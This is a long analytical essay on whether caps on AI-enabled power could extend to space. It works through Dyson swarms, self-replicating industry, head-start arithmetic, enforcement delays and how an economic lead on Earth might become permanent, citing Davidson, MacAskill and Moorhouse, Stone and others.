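# Extending Caps on AI-Enabled Power to Space Resources

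## What a power cap is, and why space matters to it

A power cap is a proposed rule for a world with very capable artificial intelligence (AI). It would set a binding limit on the share of AI-enabled power that any single actor may hold. Nearly all the energy and matter that industry could use is beyond Earth, so a cap that covered only Earth might not stop an actor from growing past the limit in space. Drafters will still think first of Earth, because the data centres, factories and armies are here.

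### What the cap would limit

AI-enabled power means the economic, military and political power that comes from controlling advanced AI and the industry it runs. The online essay *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can carry out its will against resistance. Inspectors cannot measure that probability directly, so a workable cap has to count proxies for it, such as computing capacity, energy use, industrial output or weapons. Counting only one of them would leave gaps, because one form of power converts into another. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes political power as largely the product of economic, military and ideological power.

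An actor is a state, company, person or coalition whose holdings count together. If holdings were counted separately, a company could evade the cap by spreading its machines over five subsidiaries, and two allied governments could evade it by each staying just below the limit.

A cap is meant to rule out what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists what such a lead might allow. The leading project might quickly automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed, and seize space resources while blocking everyone else from following. This scenario, which the note calls speculative, also assumes a fast jump, inside one project, from human-level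 AI to AI far beyond human ability.

A ceiling on shares does not automatically prevent domination, because domination depends on how much one actor holds compared with those who can combine against it. Suppose one actor holds 40 per cent of the total and sixty others hold 1 per cent each. If the sixty cannot coordinate, the large actor may be able to dominate them one at a time. A useful ceiling probably has to be well below half, and how far below is a political judgement.

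Even dictators today rely on soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse an order or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that automated armies and bureaucracies loyal to one person would remove that check, which is one reason to want a cap on AI-enabled power. The same technology could make a seizure of power permanent, because a regime could store a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI model and staff itself with fresh copies indefinitely. A cap that lapses after ten years might therefore protect nobody. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, adds that people in authority might remove limits that become inconvenient to them. Unequal growth also keeps pushing the faster-growing party towards any cap. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a proposed AI agreement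 between the United States and China, Scott Alexander imagines one economy growing 150 per cent a year and another growing 100 per cent. After ten years the faster one is about nine times bigger.

There is a reasonable case against making a cap permanent. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), Will MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless reauthorised, for example after 20 years, and he lists the use of space resources among the matters that nobody is yet wise enough to settle. He cites Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, whose interim founding agreements made it easier to bring in countries other than the United States. But an actor that outgrew the rest during a lapse could block renewal, so a cap with an expiry date would need to stay in force by default while the parties renegotiate.

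### How much lies off Earth

The agreement Alexander describes would keep any country from pulling ahead of the others by confining AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all the parties would monitor. This works only as long as the growth stays in those zones. A few figures show how much growth could happen elsewhere.

The International Astronomical Union, in a resolution that gives standard values for the Sun, IAU (2015), set the Sun's nominal output at 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts. At Earth's distance that comes to about 1,361 watts on each square metre facing the Sun. Earth blocks a disc of sunlight about 6,370 kilometres in radius, which makes the total reaching the planet about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. That is one part in 2.2 billion of what the Sun gives off. The rest goes past. (MacAskill and Moorhouse put Earth's share at "around two-billionths", which is roughly four times too high; one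 two-billionth is close.)

World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, so this averages about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) starts from a slightly higher figure, 633 exajoules a year. Both figures round to 2 × 10¹³ watts. The sunlight reaching Earth carries more than 8,000 times as much power as people use, and the Sun's total output is about 19 trillion times as much.

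Heat is a second limit on industry on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on the planet would warm it by tens of degrees centigrade. That much power is about 4,000 times present energy use, so industry could grow a great deal before reaching this limit.

Nachtrieb and Smith work out how soon steady growth would reach such limits. If D is present energy use, C the ceiling and r the yearly growth rate, the time to reach the ceiling is

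t = ln(C / D) / r

The logarithm is about 9 for the sunlight reaching Earth and about 31 for the Sun's whole output. With growth of 3 per cent a year, demand would match the sunlight reaching Earth after about 300 years and the Sun's output after about 1,000. With growth of 15 per cent, the recent rate for AI's electricity use, the times fall to about 60 and 200 years. These figures illustrate compounding but are a poor forecast, because AI used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and a small young sector can grow at 15 per cent far more easily than a whole economy can. (One of the paper's two authors works at Blue Origin, a company that builds rockets.) Still, at any constant growth rate, a ceiling two billion times higher takes only about three and a half times as long to reach.

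Suppose a 20 per cent cap counts only what an actor holds on Earth, and let energy stand in for power. One actor uses 20 per cent of the world's energy and also builds solar collectors in space that supply ten times as much as all of humanity uses today. Inspectors on Earth would find that it complies with the cap, but its share of all energy, on Earth and in space, would be 10.2 parts out of 11, or about 93 per cent. The collectors would supply the equivalent of about one part in two trillion of the Sun's output. Panels that convert a fifth of the light, at Earth's distance from the Sun, would need to cover a little over 700,000 square kilometres to do this, an area somewhat larger than Texas.

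The example slightly overstates the actor's advantage. Energy gives an actor power only through machines that compute, manufacture or fight. Those machines must also be in space, or the energy must be sent down to Earth, where everyone can see it arrive. Still, MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that an actor could come to dominate others this way without taking military action or making them poorer in absolute terms. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, examines a related way a leading country might come to control more than 99 per cent of world output.

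### The machinery of an escape

The first mover is the first actor to start large-scale, self-expanding industry in space. Accounts of what it might do rely on two kinds of machine and one claim about warfare.

A Dyson swarm is a very large number of solar collectors in orbit around a star. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed capturing a star's output in 1960. A solid shell around the Sun would be unstable and mechanically impossible, so the practical version is a cloud of separate satellites. Nachtrieb and Smith describe the satellites beaming power to planets and space stations by laser or microwave, though a computer in orbit could also use the power where it is collected.

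A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself, and other machines, from material it finds. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare its cargo to an acorn, which is mostly food plus the machinery that turns genetic information into an oak and eventually a forest. The most important figure for any such system is its doubling time, the time self-expanding industry takes to double in size, because a short doubling time could turn a small head start into a very large one.

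Defence dominance means that holding a place requires far fewer resources than capturing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is probably true of star systems, because an attacker has to cross enormous distances and a defender could fill the approaches with dust that would destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. They acknowledge that they know of no standard discussion of the question, and that popular portrayals of interstellar war give the advantage to the side that strikes first.

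Much of what this section describes does not exist. Satellites have run on solar panels for decades, launch costs have fallen, largely thanks to SpaceX, and space agencies have brought small samples home from asteroids. But nobody has built a Dyson swarm, a self-replicating spacecraft, or a working asteroid mine. A swarm is physically possible, since it is a great many satellites. Living cells show that self-replication is possible in general, but a machine that replicates unattended using asteroid rock is still a projection, as are the AI systems that would design and run it. Defence dominance between stars is a conjecture, since nobody has fought an interstellar war, and the cap itself is a proposal.

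### How long a signal takes

The distances, by contrast, are known to high precision. No signal travels faster than light, which moves at 299,792,458 metres per second. Astronomers measure distances between planets in astronomical units, each about the average distance from Earth to the Sun. *Nominal values for selected solar and planetary quantities* (2016) gives the exact length as 149,597,870,700 metres. Light covers one unit in 499 seconds, a little over eight minutes. The delays below follow from that figure and standard astronomical distances, and those for the planets vary because the planets move.

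| Journey | Distance | One-way light delay |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds |
| Earth to Mars | 55 to 400 million km | 3 to 22 minutes |
| Earth to Neptune | 29 to 31 astronomical units | about 4 hours |
| Earth to the nearest star, Proxima Centauri | 4.2 light-years | 4.2 years |
| Across the Milky Way | about 100,000 light-years | about 100,000 years |
| Earth to the Andromeda galaxy | about 2.5 million light-years | about 2.5 million years |

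These are the minimum times for news to arrive, and enforcement takes longer. The enforcement delay is the time from a breach of the cap until a response takes effect. If the enforcer is on Earth, news of the breach must reach Earth and the response must travel back, so an order to shut down a machine near Proxima Centauri could not take effect until more than eight years after the breach. Sending a fleet instead of an order would take far longer. Inside the solar system, light delay hardly matters because governments need days to make decisions, but the months or years a spacecraft takes to reach the outer planets matter much more. Between stars, light delay alone would make even a perfectly prepared enforcer on Earth years late. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes a "nightwatchman", an AI enforcer limited to a few rules and carried aboard every probe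 that leaves the solar system.

Whether a power cap can extend beyond Earth therefore depends on three questions. The first is whether a first mover could escape a cap that applies only on Earth, given that its rivals can see its rockets launch. If it could, the second is how a rule could limit shares of space resources, and whether those shares would be measured in sunlight, rock or whole star systems. The third is whether anyone could enforce that rule near Neptune or around another star, against an actor that had years to prepare before the first response arrived.

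## How an economic lead on Earth could become permanent in space

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay he calls speculative and tentative, gives two arguments for how a country might outgrow all the others. The first is about growth on Earth after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do people's mental and physical work. The second is about resources that nobody owns yet, above all the sunlight in space, and explains how a lead that would otherwise fade could last.

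### Why a bigger economy pulls ahead

Countries have recently doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson expects AGI to break this pattern, because a country could then spend its output on making more workers (AI systems and robots), who would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. The growth rate would itself keep rising. He represents this with a hyperbolic equation:

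Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is time, and k sets how strongly an economy's size raises its growth rate. Differentiating gives dY/dt = kY², so the percentage growth rate is kY. An economy twice as large therefore grows twice as fast in percentage terms.

Suppose one country produces 3 units and another produces 2, and k is set so that they initially grow at 3 and 2 per cent a year. The larger country's share of their combined output starts at 60 per cent and rises to 69 per cent after 20 years, 86 per cent after 30 and 98 per cent after 33. A few months later, its output under the formula becomes infinite, while the smaller country's output has tripled.

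No real economy can reach infinite output, so the equation can only describe the period before growth meets some physical limit. But a weaker claim is enough for Davidson's argument. A country whose output is 50 per cent larger than its rival's, at today's growth of about 3 per cent, is roughly 14 years ahead. Suppose the rival follows the same path 14 years behind, and output eventually doubles every two years. The leader is then seven doublings ahead and produces 128 times as much as the rival, or over 99 per cent of their combined output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much, but he thinks it plausible that output could double in weeks at the limits of technology.

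### Trade and copying

Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, so the contest is between trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country that wants to outgrow everyone else therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Such a country could keep trading, because its ability to stop would let it hold out for terms that preserved its lead.

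Davidson thinks the leader in AI could cross that line. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If the United States grew eightfold relative to everyone else, it would produce a little over 70 per cent of world output. The comparison is loose, because Britain started from about 1 per cent and took four centuries. A bloc could cross the line more easily, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

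Breaking off trade would be painful, since no country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines a break that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. Each side's share of world output would stay the same, and if output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months.

He is more convinced by the objection that laggards can copy. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt technologies others had already invented. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Rivals can train their own models on the answers of any AI a company sells access to, and can take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

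Commerce would spread the technology further. AI labour is worth most in combination with factories, raw materials and human workers, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI companies competing for customers would help German factories build advanced robots, and the next generation of robots would then start out in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban sales that make Americans richer. Davidson thinks a government might do so if a small group had seized power and wanted its economy to outgrow the rest of the world's, or if a bloc of allies extended today's export controls on AI chips to leave authoritarian rivals behind.

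A bloc's members would also have to worry about each other. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. Fifty-one of them could band together and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to prefer a rule under which no faction outgrows the rest, although a shared ideology or a strong central government could hold the winning group together.

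Other writers doubt that leads in AI last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises the case for giving up regulation to win an AI race, argues that leads shrink much faster than supporters of racing assume, perhaps mainly because AI developers keep getting more out of the same computing power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also questions whether a lead would let a state dominate others by force. States can steal AI models because current cybersecurity cannot stop them, and a state that fears subjugation may sabotage or attack a rival's project. A leader might also need a large enough advantage to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. The US economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the US government cannot dictate terms to Russia.

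How much copying helps a follower depends on how fast it is relative to invention. In the model of AI competition in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower does its own research and also closes a fixed fraction, δ, of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader. If the leader's own research outpaces the follower's by a constant amount d each month, the gap settles at d/δ, which is ten times d when δ is 10 per cent. Copying therefore limits the lead but does not eliminate it. If AI makes both sides' research 100 times faster and copying stays at its old pace, the gap becomes 100 times larger. If copying speeds up just as much, the gap does not change. Which case is closer to the truth depends largely on whether followers have good AI of their own to reverse-engineer the leader's products. Davidson says he is most uncertain about this.

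### Simulating a lasting lead

For RAND, a US research organisation, Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, simulated a leader and a follower who differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much computing hardware and other capital they own. Some forces shrink these gaps, including diffusion. Others widen them: using AI more widely improves it, and better AI leads to wider use. When hardware is plentiful and AI does not speed up its own improvement, the gap widens if

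βρ > λₓλ_z

where β is the strength of the link from use to quality, ρ is the strength of the link from quality to use, and λₓ and λ_z are the rates at which gaps in quality and in use would close on their own.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The two sides tended back towards parity in about a fifth of the runs. Between 39 and 62 per cent of runs reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, depending on how long the initial head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. A hundredfold gap means the leader has 99 per cent of the pair's income.

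Sytsma emphasises that these percentages are not forecasts, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the parameters. The parameter for how far AI speeds up its own improvement was equally likely to fall anywhere from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight runs started with a self-accelerating leader. Those runs produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. Of the remaining runs, roughly 1,500, only 82 produced such a gap, or about 5 per cent. For a reader who doubts that AI will accelerate its own progress, the 5 per cent figure is the relevant result.

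Sytsma also simulated a follower that restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure once the leader's income is five times its own. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without self-accelerating AI and in about 12 per cent of the cases with it. Acting earlier worked better, so an enforcer who waits for an unmistakable breach of a cap may act too late, though the model leaves out alliances, third countries and military power. In a plain-language summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-accelerating AI and about 14.5 years without it.

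### Taking what nobody owns

Growth on Earth cannot continue forever, because technology and energy both have limits. When the leader reaches them, it stops pulling away and the others catch up. Davidson's second argument, the Grabbing New Resources Argument, is that the leader might seize new resources before that happens. He lists the high seas and patents as examples, but sunlight in space matters far more. A country that took the solar system's resources during a temporary lead would control more than 99.9 per cent of everything available, and could plausibly go on to control resources beyond it.

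Davidson distinguishes two ways the race for space resources could work. In the first, actors take resources in proportion to their economic output, so a country with 60 per cent of world output gets 60 per cent of the solar system. Its share becomes permanent but does not grow, since rivals who later match its technology will still have only 40 per cent of the resources to use it on. In the second, the race is winner-takes-all, and the same country ends up with more than 90 per cent.

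Suppose a leader holds 25 per cent of the Earth's natural resources, and a temporary lead in technology has raised its share of world output to 60 per cent. Once everyone has the same technology, output roughly follows resources, so the leader's share falls back to about 25 per cent.

| What happens in space during the lead | Leader's share once rivals catch up |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes anything | about 25 per cent |
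| Actors take shares in proportion to output | about 60 per cent |
| Winner takes all | more than 90 per cent |

The outcome could fall in between. Suppose the ratio of the two sides' space holdings equals the ratio of their outputs raised to the power n. With n = 1, the division is proportional. With n = 2, a country with 60 per cent of output would get 69 per cent of space. It would get more than 90 per cent only if n were above about 5.4. A mild advantage to size would therefore leave the result much closer to the proportional case.

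Davidson does not settle which case holds. Other countries have a strong reason to stop a country with 60 per cent of output from taking everything, since they would then be at its mercy. But the leader might find a way to promise credibly that it would respect their sovereignty, and they might then resist less. Moving first might also bring advantages, either because early industry in space multiplies quickly or because the first arrival can keep others out.

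If shares of space followed shares of output, a cap that held every actor to 25 per cent on Earth would tend to hold them to about 25 per cent in space as well, without a separate rule. This assumes that every actor goes to space. A country that stays on Earth gets nothing, whatever its output, and those that go divide its share among themselves.

### A ceiling that counts only Earth

Take the opposite assumption, that one actor goes to space and the others do not, and ask how small a fleet of collectors would defeat a ceiling on Earth. With energy again standing in for power, and humanity using 2 × 10¹³ watts, a ceiling of 25 per cent allows the actor 5 × 10¹² watts on Earth. If it adds X watts in space, its true share is

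(5 × 10¹² + X) / (2 × 10¹³ + X)

This reaches one half when X is 10¹³ watts, which is half of what humanity uses today, and 90 per cent when X is 1.3 × 10¹⁴ watts. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a collector that converts 20 per cent of the light yields about 272 watts per square metre. The actor therefore needs roughly 37,000 square kilometres of collectors to pass one half, an area a little smaller than Switzerland, and 480,000 to pass 90 per cent, an area a little smaller than Spain.

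A stricter ceiling would not help much. The table compares this actor with one that has almost no energy on Earth, such as a company that sells everything it owns to pay for its fleet.

| Share of all energy, on Earth and in space | Collectors needed by an actor with 25 per cent on Earth | Collectors needed by an actor with almost nothing on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 37,000 km² | 73,000 km² |
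| 90 per cent | 480,000 km² | 660,000 km² |
| 99 per cent | 5.4 million km² | 7.3 million km² |

Even a ceiling close to zero would only double the area needed to pass one half and add about 40 per cent to the area needed to pass 90 per cent.

The example assumes that everyone else stands still, both on Earth and in space. If energy use on Earth grew tenfold before the actor started, all the areas would be ten times larger, and if rivals built their own collectors, the actor's share would fall. The example also assumes that the collectors always face the Sun and never wear out, and that no energy is lost on the way to the machines that use it. It leaves out the cost of mining the materials, launching and assembling the collectors, and getting rid of waste heat. One simplification understates the actor's advantage. Most of the 2 × 10¹³ watts is the heat content of fuel, much of which engines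 and power stations waste. The collectors supply electricity, so each watt in space would do more work than an average watt on Earth.

### Could a company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson says it is unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by being first to automate AI research, then keep it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors.

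It would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a competitor caught up. The world's stock is worth about $400 trillion, far too much for the company to buy. Davidson generously assumes that the company has $1 trillion of capital and nine months. If that capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion and pass the rest of the world. But he expects capital to double about once a year soon after AGI arrives, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that the company might start from more capable AI than he had assumed, which makes faster doubling more plausible.

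A company's one advantage over a country in keeping a lead is that its managers can refuse any sale that would help rivals catch up, whereas a government has to restrain thousands of firms. The company's main weakness is that it operates under some government's laws, and that government would have strong national security reasons to step in.

### Does space decide anything?

MacAskill and Moorhouse list races to grab resources in space among the challenges that rapid AI progress could bring. That leaves open whether such races would matter much if someone had already become dominant on Earth.

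Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, divides the contest for humanity's long-term future into three stages. In the first, an actor could take control of the Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, an actor could take control of the solar system by building a Dyson swarm. If that does not happen either, the contest moves on to the galaxy. Stone guesses that the first stage settles about 70 per cent of the long-term outcome, the second about 30 per cent, and the third almost none. The third counts for so little because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could stop others from leaving for the stars, and if several actors did leave, none would be likely to take the whole galaxy.

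In an exchange with Stone, Davidson guessed that growth on Earth alone would give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, in which case the second stage would add little. The figures are consistent with this guess, since energy use could double about 12 times before waste heat warmed the planet by tens of degrees, and the leader in Davidson's example needed a lead of only seven doublings to produce 99 per cent of output. The guess is also consistent with his claim that a lead on Earth is temporary, provided the leader uses that lead to disarm its rivals or to claim space before they can. Stone's reply to this kind of argument is that an actor trailing on Earth could still overtake the leader by starting earlier in space or by investing much more there.

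Both are giving personal judgements with little engineering to go on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, complains in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that almost nobody has worked out how hard a Dyson swarm or a self-replicating probe would be to build, even with very capable AI to do the work. The only public exception it could think of is Damon Binder's study of energy after AGI, which found that a simple solar power system built by plentiful robot labour could double in weeks. Growth that fast on Earth would make Davidson's guess more likely, although the same robots might do nearly as well in orbit.

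A power cap would change these odds. Stone's 70 per cent includes all the futures in which somebody wins on Earth, and an effective cap on Earth would rule out most of them. The contest for the Sun would then decide much more than 30 per cent of the remaining futures.

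## How self-replicating machines turn a head start into a share of the solar system

The value of a head start in space depends mainly on how quickly industry there doubles. Nobody can measure that yet, but several writers have tried to estimate it.

### The loop

Self-expanding industry runs in a loop. Robots dig up rock and separate the useful ore. Furnaces and electrolytic cells turn the ore into metal, glass and other materials. Machine tools and robots shape these into solar collectors and more diggers, furnaces and machine tools. The new collectors power the new machines, and the next round starts with more equipment and power.

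Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, divides a self-replicating factory into a power station, a system that produces materials, a system that shapes and assembles them, and a transport system that brings in whatever the factory cannot make. The factory need not copy itself exactly. Shubov counts a doubling when its mass, energy production and machine production have all doubled, and estimates that 10 to 12 doublings would take a first colony to several million tonnes of machinery and 20 to 50 gigawatts of power. Another 15 to 18 would bring its power to between 5 and 10 petawatts, which is 250 to 500 times what humanity uses today. A Dyson swarm would take about 30 more. The full sequence would take about 60 years at one doubling a year, or about five years at one a month.

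One month is probably close to the minimum doubling time for heavy machinery of this kind. Shubov looked at how long industrial machines take to produce their own mass in product. A machine that makes steel pipe takes two days, and machines that make nuts take 10 to 26. A finished part has to pass through about five machines and robotic assemblers, so the total is 12 to 20 days. Energy sets a similar limit. Shubov cites designs for large space power stations that weigh up to 20 kilograms per kilowatt, and a figure of 80 megajoules to extract a kilogram of aluminium. A station of that weight would need about 19 days to generate enough energy to extract its own mass in aluminium. Both estimates assume no waiting, breakdowns or transport, so actual doubling would take longer. Thin mirrors would need far less metal per kilowatt and might double faster.

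MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar range using an economic argument. They estimate that a capable robot could pay for itself in less than six months, so a robot workforce that grew only by reinvesting its own earnings might double within months. They also note that the floating plant duckweed can double its mass in under 48 hours, though duckweed, unlike self-replicating machines, doesn't need smelted metal to grow.

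### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known timetable comes from *Eternity in six hours*, in which Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) examined whether a civilisation like ours could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They concluded that the launches would take about six hours of the Sun's output. Collecting that energy would require a Dyson swarm, so they estimated how long one would take to build. They considered only what known physics and full automation would allow, and set aside who would want to pay for it.

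Their plan dismantles the planet Mercury. Half its mass, spread over a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They make five assumptions:

- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
- The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to Mercury as useful power.
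- A tenth of that power throws material into space. The rest goes on breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing material, or is lost.
- Turning the material into collectors and placing them in the right orbits takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

On these assumptions Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

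It is easy to mistake the five years for the doubling time, but the doubling time is much shorter. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre. A third of that reaches the planet as power and a tenth of the third lifts rock, which leaves 300 watts for lifting. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules, so each square metre of collector lifts roughly a tonne a year. Half of that tonne is usable, which is enough for about 135 square metres of new collector. These arrive five years late, but they arrive in great numbers. If A(t) is the collector area at time t, in years, then

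dA/dt = 135 × A(t − 5)

Steady exponential growth at a yearly rate r satisfies this equation when r × e^(5r) = 135, which gives r ≈ 0.98 and a doubling time of a little over eight months. This rate is consistent with the plan's start and end points. Growing from one square kilometre to a full sphere takes 55 doublings, and Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable allows about 36 years, including the five years to place the last collectors. The final four years contain about six doublings, so some 98 per cent of the material leaves in that time.

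The same equation shows that faster factories would speed the plan up far more than better collectors would. If processing took one year instead of five, the doubling time would fall to about ten weeks. If each collector produced a tenth as many successors, the doubling time would rise only to about 13 months.

An actor building the swarm would be far ahead of everyone on Earth long before finishing it. On these inputs, the actor would have about 6,700 square kilometres of collectors near Mercury after roughly a decade, enough to deliver as much power as humanity now uses. The swarm would reach one-thousandth of its full size ten doublings, or about seven years, before completion. It would then catch 3.8 × 10²³ watts of sunlight and, after losing two-thirds of that in conversion, supply over six billion times as much power as humanity now uses.

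The model includes energy, rock and time, but not the mines, furnaces and launchers that would have to multiply along with the collectors. This omission makes its results more optimistic.

A model based on Mars shows how much that omission matters. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith 2021), by an Edinburgh undergraduate (not the Smith who co-wrote with Nachtrieb), proposes putting 5.5 billion mirrors in orbit around Mars, enough to supply Earth with the 18.5 trillion watts it used in 2019. Smith prefers Mars partly because it is much easier to reach. Robots would build the mirrors on the surface, and an electromagnetic launcher would fire one into orbit every five seconds.

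In Smith's first simulation there is only one launcher, and the swarm is still far short of its target after 125 years. Extra power from the mirrors does not make the launcher fire faster, so the swarm grows by the same amount each year, and launching all the mirrors would take about 870 years. When Smith adds one launcher a year, the swarm reaches its target in 47 years if 90 per cent of the power stays on Mars for further building, and in 83 years if half of it does. Allowing a few years for setting up, Smith estimates about 50 years in all. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would produce about seven trillion times as much power and take less time, because nothing in their model limits the doubling.

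The advantage from a head start also depends on the kind of growth. Suppose one rival builds for 50 years and the other starts a year later. With one launcher each, the early starter has 50 years of launches to the other's 49, or 50.5 per cent of the total. If each adds a launcher every year and launches are limited only by the number of launchers, the total grows with the square of time and the early starter has 51 per cent. If everything doubles every eight months, it has 74 per cent.

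### What a head start is worth

The general relation is short. Two actors begin with equal starting factories of size S, and both double in time T. The first starts at time zero and the second starts later by L. At any later time t, the first has S × 2^(t/T) and the second has S × 2^((t − L)/T). Dividing one by the other gives

first : second = 2^(L/T) : 1

The ratio does not depend on the time t, so when the two actors have used up a finite pool of material or sunlight, they will have divided it in that ratio. The first actor's share is 1 / (1 + 2^(−L/T)).

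| Doubling time | One-month lead | Six-month lead | One-year lead | Five-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 67% | 98.5% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 3 months | 56% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% |
| 8 months | 52% | 63% | 74% | 99.5% |
| 1 year | 51% | 59% | 67% | 97% |
| 5 years | 50% | 52% | 53% | 67% |

The advantage from a head start depends only on the ratio of the lead to the doubling time, so a one-month lead with monthly doubling gives the same advantage as a five-year lead with five-year doubling. In Davidson's terms, each actor takes space in proportion to the size of its industry, but when the doubling time is short relative to the lead, the result is almost the same as winner-takes-all, even though no actor blocks another.

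Adding rivals limits the leader's share less than one might expect. Suppose ten actors have equal starting factories, and one starts before the other nine. It would pass 25 per cent of the pool with a lead of 1.6 doubling times and 50 per cent with a lead of 3.2. If industry doubled every month, those leads would be about seven weeks and a little over three months. A 25 per cent cap on shares of space would then depend on all ten starting within weeks of each other.

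A latecomer can catch up by starting with a factory 2^(L/T) times the size of the leader's starting factory, where L is the leader's head start and T is the doubling time. With a one-year lead and a one-year doubling time, that means investing twice as much, which a rich country could manage. With the same lead and a one-month doubling time, it means investing 4,096 times as much.

Stone has published similar estimates for a Dyson swarm. In one example, the first mover has about five times as much energy as its rival after some 36 years. In another, the first mover's collectors cover about 80 times their original area after four years and about 150 times after five. A rival who noticed after four years would have to spend $40 billion to match an initial $500 million. This growth implies a doubling time of about eight months, the same as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, and at that rate a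 fivefold advantage would correspond to a lead of about a year and a half. The agreement is weak confirmation, because Stone's numbers come from his own reworking of their model. He has not published the reworked model, partly because he worries about the risks of arguing that swarms are easier to build than people think, so others can't check his changes. He calls his estimate of 20 to 60 years for a full swarm a subjective opinion.

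### Would a rival wait a year?

The table assumes a head start, and the argument is weakest on why anyone would have one. An actor that could build self-expanding industry in space could also build it on Earth. Any government that understood the arithmetic would see that a year's delay was ruinous and would start as soon as it could. If several actors had the same technology, their starting dates might differ by only weeks.

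Waste heat would also push them into space. Energy use on Earth can double only about 12 times before waste heat warms the planet by tens of degrees, and Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that one or two more doublings would bring its surface to the boiling point of water. Industry that doubled every month would reach that point in little over a year. Every fast-growing actor would therefore need to move into space at about the same stage of its growth, so an actor that reached that stage first on Earth would also have a head start in space.

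Stone suggests several ways someone could still gain a lead. An asteroid-mining company might already have most of the equipment in place. Other countries might be too busy competing on Earth to spare the resources. Someone might disguise a swarm as a mining operation, though he gives that only about a one-in-five chance of working and doesn't think it would work for long.

Orbital timing could delay a rival even if it were ready to launch. Good opportunities to launch from Earth to Mars come about every 26 months. A rival that just missed one would start 26 months behind and, if its machines doubled every eight months, would end up with about 10 per cent of the pool. Launch opportunities for Mercury come about three times a year, so a rival that just missed one would start about four months behind. It would end up with 41 per cent of the pool if the machines doubled every eight months, and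 6 per cent if they doubled every month. The Moon is only a few days away at any time of the month, so a race that began there would be much more even.

The relation also assumes that both sides grow equally fast, and over a long race a small difference in growth rate can outweigh a large head start. Suppose the leader doubles every 8 months for 36 years, which is 54 doublings. A rival whose doubling time is one-tenth shorter, at 7.2 months, completes 54 doublings in 32.4 years, so it could start more than three and a half years late and still catch up. Late starters may well have better machines, since designs will improve while the leader's first shipment is on its way. But at least half the machines in an industry that keeps doubling are less than one doubling time old, so a leader that learned of a better design could switch to it quickly. A latecomer could therefore win this way only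 if it kept its improvements to itself.

### What would slow the loop

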